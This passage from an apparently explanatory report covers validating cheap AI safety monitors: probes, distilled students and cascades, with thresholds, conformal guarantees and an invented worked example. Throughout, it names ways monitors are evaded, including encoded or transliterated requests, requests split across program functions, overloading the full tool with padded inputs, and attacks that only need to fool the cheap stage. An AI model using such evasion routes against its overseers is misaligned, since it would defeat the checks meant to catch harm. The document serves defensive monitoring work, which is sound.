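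The method produced estimates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evidence is weaker at the lowest probabilities. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests where those samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being left out, and the remaining comparisons at that probability often depend on one or two harmful answers. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

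Angell and colleagues went on to predict the worst case among requests outside the sample. If a share F(τ) of requests have a probability of harm no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and used it to predict the worst case in the other 70%, which worked well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also had a paraphrase in the 30%. Predicting harm from entirely new requests would be harder.

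*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to events as rare as one in a billion. Angell and colleagues had made the modified copy using examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get if the behaviour almost never happens. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the copy's weights with a training signal related to the event, so they don't need to observe the event first. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original.

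They tested the method on more than 300 events with two small models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events, such as whether particular tokens appear in the output, were simple enough to have reliable reference probabilities. For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is crude but enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

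As with approximate posteriors, the weights can look steady even if the copy omits an entire type of failure, and the estimate will then usually be too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't rule this out.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had earlier set out a more ambitious goal of estimating tail risk from the structure of the network. They argued that testers may search thoroughly for inputs that cause a catastrophe and find none, even though the model later fails in deployment. For example, if a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is independently active on a tenth of inputs, the probability is 10⁻²⁰, which is too low to detect by random sampling. Real features are rarely independent, though, and in the researchers' experiments such methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

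The methods of Angell and Yang estimate how often a model produces a rare output for a fixed input. A monitor usually gives the same verdict every time it processes the same input, so its misses depend on which requests people send. To estimate its miss rate in this way, a developer would need a model P that gives the probability of each harmful request in real traffic. They would also need a generator Q that more often writes requests the monitor misses. The estimate would be

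miss rate = average, over requests x from Q, of [ P(x) / Q(x) ] · miss(x)

Someone would also have to confirm, without relying on either tool, that the generated requests are harmful. The closest existing work may be a 2024 method by Wu and Hilton, which Yang and colleagues describe. It estimates how often random inputs lead a model to predict a particular next token, when the same input always produces the same prediction.

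The hardest part is estimating P. If nobody has yet sent requests in a certain cipher, a model of past traffic will give such requests almost no probability, and the estimate will practically ignore them. The misses found using Q would still be useful as test cases, but they would also be useful to attackers, so the developer would have to keep the generator secure.

### A shortcut published with its false negatives

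Interpretability researchers have studied in unusual detail what one of their shortcuts misses. The shortcut stands in for activation patching, which shows which components of a network cause a behaviour. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its value from a second prompt, and measures how much the result changes. Each component needs its own run, so testing every component of a large model takes too much compute.

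Attribution patching approximates all the effects at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute gradients:

effect ≈ (new value − old value) · gradient

The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, so the approximation can fail badly when the change is large. In 2024, János Kramár, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two situations where the approximation misses important components, and proposed a corrected version called AtP*.

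Gradient estimates can miss large effects in attention, which sets how much weight each token gets. Suppose the weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) and patching changes s from 10 to −10. The weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the curve is nearly flat at s = 10, so the estimated fall is only 0.0009. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly, which takes little extra computation, and uses the gradient only for the later steps.

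The other problem is that opposing effects can cancel in the estimate. A component may raise the output directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.6 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.4. If the gradient overstates the second effect as 1.0, the estimate is zero and the component disappears from the list. AtP* repeats the gradient calculation while blocking the path through one layer at a time, then averages the sizes of the results. The two effects are then less likely to cancel in every calculation.

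Researchers can run full activation patching on the components that AtP* ranks highest, as in a cascade. This wastes a run on each component that AtP* overrates, and it misses any that AtP* ranks too low to be tested. To bound these false negatives, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues patch random sets of the low-ranked components together and calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large an effect any one of them could still have. The calculation works best when the components' effects roughly add up.

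A developer building a monitor that approximates the full tool could follow the same steps: find out why the approximation fails, correct it, and then bound the remaining error. The group test is harder to apply here. One run of a network can test hundreds of patched components together, but the full tool can't reliably judge hundreds of unrelated requests in one pass, so the developer has to audit cleared requests one at a time.

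## How would these checks be combined to approve one cheap monitor?

A developer whose cheap monitor misses some attacks can still use it in a cascade, where the full tool judges only the inputs that the cheap monitor sends it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described screening traffic this way, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. A cascade needs much the same validation as a cheap monitor that replaces the full tool, because it misses every harmful input that the cheap monitor clears.

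### Two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the score is at most τ₁, clear the input.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, run the full tool and use its verdict.
- If the score is at least τ₂, flag the input.

The average cost per input, in a formula from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, C₂ is the cost of the full tool and f is the share of inputs that go on to the full tool. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and the full tool costs as much as the main model. Passing on 5% of inputs then costs 5.1%, about a twentieth of running the full tool on everything.

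If the cheap monitor is itself a language model, its compute, C₁, makes up most of the total. In an early cascade by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the cheap classifier used a third as much compute as the strong one and passed about 10% of traffic to it, so the cheap classifier accounted for 77% of the total. This system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with their previous one, but a factor of three came from a more efficient strong classifier, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two. Replacing the cheap classifier with a probe cut compute by a further factor of about eight.

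### What cascades have achieved

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran several cheap monitors as a first stage before a classifier as large as the main model. Using either a moving-average probe or a classifier made by retraining one layer of the main model, they cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance on their test sets.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. About 2% of inputs went to Gemini, assuming the probe's cost is negligible and inputs are of similar length. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8%. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that the cascade has a lower error is weak, but the evidence that it is much cheaper is strong. Like a single probe, a cascade with a low weighted error can still miss some kinds of attack.

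The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues has the best evidence from deliberate attacks. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts (0.005 per thousand), compared with five in 569,000 (0.009 per thousand) for the early cascade. One vulnerability is too few to show that the newer system is safer, because its true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to look for conversations with serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. It sent the inputs with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. For a fixed amount of compute, this worked better than either monitor alone. But half of the test inputs were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. If only 1% of traffic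 is harmful, the median input is harmless, and this rule would send mostly harmless inputs to the language model.

### Why a cascade can beat the full tool

It seems odd that a weak monitor could improve a strong one by withholding inputs from it. It can do so by withholding harmless inputs that the strong monitor would have flagged by mistake. Suppose the full tool flags 95% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones, while the cheap monitor passes on 99% of harmful inputs and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade flags

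0.99 × 95% ≈ 94% of harmful inputs

0.10 × 1% = 0.1% of harmless inputs

False alarms fall tenfold and recall falls by one point. The developer can then lower the full tool's threshold, which raises recall again but adds a few false alarms.

The gain disappears if the two monitors make the same mistakes. If the cheap monitor passes on exactly the harmless inputs that the full tool wrongly flags, the false positive rate stays at 1% and recall can only fall. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that shared mistakes are likely when both stages are the same model with different prompts. Pairing a classifier with a probe seems to work better, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. A student distilled from the full tool learns that tool's mistakes, so it will probably provide less of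 this benefit.

### What the cheap monitor clears

No later stage can recover a harmful input that the probe confidently rates as harmless, with a score below τ₁. Kramár and colleagues' probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a cascade closes that gap only for attacks that score between the thresholds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may need to fool only the weaker model.

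*WebOverlay* (2026) measured the same limit in a harmless setting, detecting pop-ups on web pages. Lightweight filters that halved the traffic to the main model discarded about a third of the real pop-ups, so the paper recommends running the main model on every page.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested a cheap monitor on unfamiliar kinds of attack. They trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, to recognise attacks on websites, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. One family was path traversal, which tricks a server into revealing private files. With the threshold set to escalate 5% of harmless requests, the classifier escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks if it had trained on that family and 55% if it had not.

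They also built cascades in which a cheap monitor forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, a commercial classifier. Each first stage missed many attacks of at least one type that Jev caught on its own. Jev alone caught 99% of path traversal attacks, but the cascade caught 79% with the ModernBERT classifier as the first stage and 19% with a simpler classifier based on short strings of characters. With hand-written rules as the first stage, the cascade caught 97% of path traversal attacks but only 73% of recently published attacks, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

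### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can set τ₁ by trying different values on labelled inputs. But a threshold that misses 2% of those may miss more of the next batch, because chance may have favoured it. Conformal risk control allows for this by adding one imaginary miss. If a threshold misses k of n harmful examples, it is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest miss rate the developer will accept. For an ε of 2%, the threshold may miss nine of 499 examples, or none of 49. With fewer than 49, no threshold qualifies.

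*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a monitor that scores a model's output as the model writes it and raises an alarm once the score crosses the threshold. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, calls the system CRC Monitor and reports that, when the researchers limited false alarms to 20%, it caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset and 32% in another, where a more complicated monitor caught 54%. The scores for the first dataset came from a model trained on similar data, and those for the second came from a general-purpose guard model. The limit on false alarms held in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of recall.

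Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that limits misses, and they tested it on mistakes in mathematics. It kept misses below the chosen limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a related guarantee to missed attacks. Its method searches for a prompt that turns an ordinary language model into a monitor with a certified miss rate and as few false alarms as possible.

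The basic method's guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 49 examples and no misses, there is still a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 2%. Schirmer and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits this chance to a level the developer chooses, and a 5% limit takes at least 149 examples. A developer with too few examples should set no threshold. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for one monitor, when certifying a 10% false-alarm rate takes 29. That monitor raised no alarms because it had no usable threshold, and Gao does not count this as a success.

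Both versions also average over inputs, so a guaranteed miss rate can hide a group of inputs on which the monitor fails, just as average recall can. One of Gao's monitors raised false alarms in two of 75 cases, well within its 5% limit. But both false alarms came from the 14 cases that involved a workplace chat program, so the rate there was 14%. Fourteen cases are too few to measure the rate well, but they show that meeting a limit overall does not guarantee meeting it in each group.

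The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that differ from the calibration examples. Kisielewicz and colleagues set a 5% limit on the share of attacks that a monitor may clear. Their ModernBERT classifier cleared 1.2% of attacks from familiar families, but it cleared 65% of path traversal attacks when that family was left out of training and calibration.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, certify each stage of a cascade on separate data and switch to a fallback if any stage fails. Their cascades answer questions, but the accounting works for monitors too:

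miss rate = share of harmful inputs that the cheap monitor clears + share that the full tool clears after receiving them

A developer who accepts a total error rate of 5% could allow 2% for the cheap monitor and 3% for the full tool. Splitting the limit this way shows which stage needs work, but the guarantee is an average over inputs. Sun and colleagues report their main results at a limit of 45% wrong answers, so the method has not yet been shown to work at the low error rates a safety monitor needs.

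### One approval from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer screens 10 million requests a day with a large classifier and wants to replace it with a distilled student model that costs 5% as much to run.

They first list the slices and set the largest recall loss they will accept in each: five percentage points for fraud, three for cyberattacks and two for weapons. They put weapons requests written in ciphers or character codes in a separate slice because distilled monitors have failed on such text before.

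Next the developer fixes both tools and their thresholds, setting each threshold to flag 0.1% of a separate sample of harmless conversations. They count false alarms per conversation because, by Gao's calculation, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps gives a 40% chance of at least one. They also check false alarms on harmless text that resembles each slice, such as chemistry homework and harmless encoded messages. Like Gao, they use the test set only once, because adjusting a threshold after seeing the results would make the next score on the same cases too optimistic.

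In a small trial, the tools disagreed on about 5% of harmful requests. At that rate, Singh's formula for paired comparisons gives a sample size of 124 cases for a five-point margin, 344 for three points and 773 for two. The developer rounds these up and runs both tools on the same requests.

| Slice | Share of harmful traffic | Margin (points) | Cases | Full tool's recall | Student's recall | Largest plausible loss (points) |
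|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 70% | 5 | 200 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 1.3 |
| Cyberattacks | 24% | 3 | 400 | 93.0% | 92.5% | 2.2 |
| Weapons, plain text | 5% | 2 | 800 | 97.0% | 96.5% | 1.6 |
| Weapons, encoded text | 1% | 2 | 800 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 32.8 |
| All, weighted by traffic | 100% | 2 | 2,200 | 91.1% | 91.3% | 1.4 |

The last column is the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the loss of recall, and a slice passes if that value is below its margin. Weighted by traffic, the student has slightly higher recall than the full tool and passes easily. But it fails badly on encoded weapons requests, where it misses 248 that the full tool catches and catches only eight that the full tool misses. The developer therefore can't let the student replace the full tool.

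Before deciding what to do instead, the developer looks for other failures by running both tools on a million old attacks, forum posts and texts in many languages. The full tool flags 500 that the other doesn't, and reviewers confirm that 120 of these are harmful. Seventy are encoded, as expected, but 30 are in Hindi written with Latin letters, which wasn't on the list of slices. The developer collects 800 new weapons requests of that kind and finds that the largest plausible loss is 1.7 points, so that slice passes.

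Experts also write 300 harmful requests and record the correct verdicts themselves. Each request is split across several functions in a computer program, and the main model has to reassemble it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attacks like this got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In the example, the student and the full tool catch the same 240 requests and miss the same 60, a fifth of the total. Keeping the full tool wouldn't help, so the developer has to improve it and then distil a new student.

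### Choosing what to escalate

The developer could instead train the current student on encoded examples. Lee and colleagues' student learned to recognise such requests after a little extra training, but a retrained student would have to repeat the whole test. For now, the developer builds a cascade. The student sends the 4% of traffic with uncertain scores to the full tool, and a simple program also sends anything that looks encoded, whatever its score, which adds another 1%. Running the student on all traffic takes 5% of the compute the full tool would need, and running the full tool on 5% of traffic takes another 5%, for a total of 10%.

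The developer tests the cascade on 800 new encoded weapons requests. The full tool alone misses 84. The cascade misses those and eight more, which the program failed to recognise as encoded and the student cleared. That is a loss of one percentage point, and it could plausibly be as high as about 1.8, so the slice passes. In Sun and colleagues' accounting, the full tool clears 80 of the cascade's 92 missed requests and the first stage clears the other 12. The developer also reruns the other slices, because the cascade uses different thresholds from the student alone.

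Whoever approves the monitor must also decide what happens when the full tool is overloaded. When Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of padding to harmless web requests, the share that one commercial classifier escalated rose from 4% to 97%. If the system clears requests whenever the full tool is overloaded, an attacker could flood the full tool with padded requests and then send a harmful one. Holding requests until the full tool is free is safer, but it slows the service for everyone.

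The cascade then runs on live traffic for a month without blocking anything, while the existing monitor continues to decide what to block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their production system's flag and escalation rates this way. Because the full tool still processes everything, the developer can also compare its verdicts with the cascade's.

### After approval

Once the cascade is in charge, the developer audits 0.1% of cleared requests every day. Half of these checks go to requests with the highest scores and half to a random sample of the rest. The audit will rarely find a dangerous request, so the developer can't rely on it to reveal that the monitor has become unsafe. They therefore decide in advance which events require a new validation:

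- The developer retrains the student, even on the same data. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained their ModernBERT classifier ten times on the same data, and the share of unfamiliar path traversal attacks that it escalated ranged from 50% to 81%. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of familiar attacks, so a test on those would not have revealed the difference.
- The full tool, a threshold or the program that recognises encoded text changes. For a probe, a new version of the model it monitors counts too.
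- The service starts accepting longer prompts, new languages or new kinds of file.
- The share of traffic that goes to the full tool leaves its usual range, say 4% to 6%.
- An audit, a user report or a published attack reveals a kind of miss that isn't on the list of slices.

Companies that rent out classifiers may not tell developers when the classifiers change. Kisielewicz and colleagues checked one such service by resending 200 old requests after 12 days, and its answers were identical. Repeating this every day costs almost nothing.

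The same procedure works for a shortened evaluation if the slices are groups of test items and the developer compares the shortened version with the full benchmark on models stronger than those used to choose the subset. Every run includes the severe items, and the fallback is to run the full benchmark before a release. For a shared dictionary, the slices are safety concepts grouped by how often they occur, and the developer compares the shared dictionary with a dedicated one and with probes on the raw internal states. If the shared dictionary has no usable feature for a concept, the developer monitors that concept with a probe.

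### Writing down the losses

Wang proposed in April 2026 that anyone who publishes a distilled model should include a Distillation Loss Statement, a short eight-item account of what the student lost. For the student in the example, it might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Screening 10 million requests a day, in front of the full tool |
| Primary metric | Recall when 0.1% of harmless conversations are flagged |
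| Other critical capabilities | Recall on weapons requests, encoded text and unusual spellings |
| Preservation targets | The full tool's verdicts and experts' labels, with a margin for each slice |
| Stress tests | Encoded, transliterated and split-up requests, and harmless lookalikes |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | 30 points of recall on encoded weapons requests; attackers who adapt to the student not tested |
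| Accepted losses | Up to 5 points on fraud, 3 on cyberattacks and 2 on weapons |
| Deployment implication | Not to be used alone; encoded text must go to the full tool |

Wang sets no limits on acceptable losses, because a loss that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another. The statement should list losses separately from any cases where the student has corrected its teacher.

The main weakness is that developers choose what to report. A developer who never thought of encoded text could fill in all eight items honestly and still miss the failure. The statement at least shows readers which slices were tested, so someone else can notice what is missing. Wang accepts that this measurement may be burdensome and suggests that a narrow, low-risk use may need only a brief statement.

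### Is it worth the cost?

In the example, the cascade saves the equivalent of 9 million runs of the full tool every day. The search for disagreements takes a million runs, and the cascade saves that much in less than three hours. The daily audit takes about 9,500 runs, which is negligible.

People's time costs more. The developer needs labels for about 4,100 test cases and 500 disagreements, which would cost about $38,000 at five minutes each and $100 an hour. If the full tool wrongly flags 0.1% of audited requests, people would have to review roughly ten false alarms a day, adding about $30,000 a year.

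Kisielewicz and colleagues estimate that running Clef, a commercial classifier with 27 billion parameters, on 10 million web requests a day would cost $614,000 a year. If the full tool costs the same, the cascade saves about $553,000 a year, which easily covers the validation and the audits. The developer breaks even at about 700,000 requests a day with one validation a year, or nearly 3 million with four. Below the break-even volume, running the full tool on everything is both cheaper and safer.
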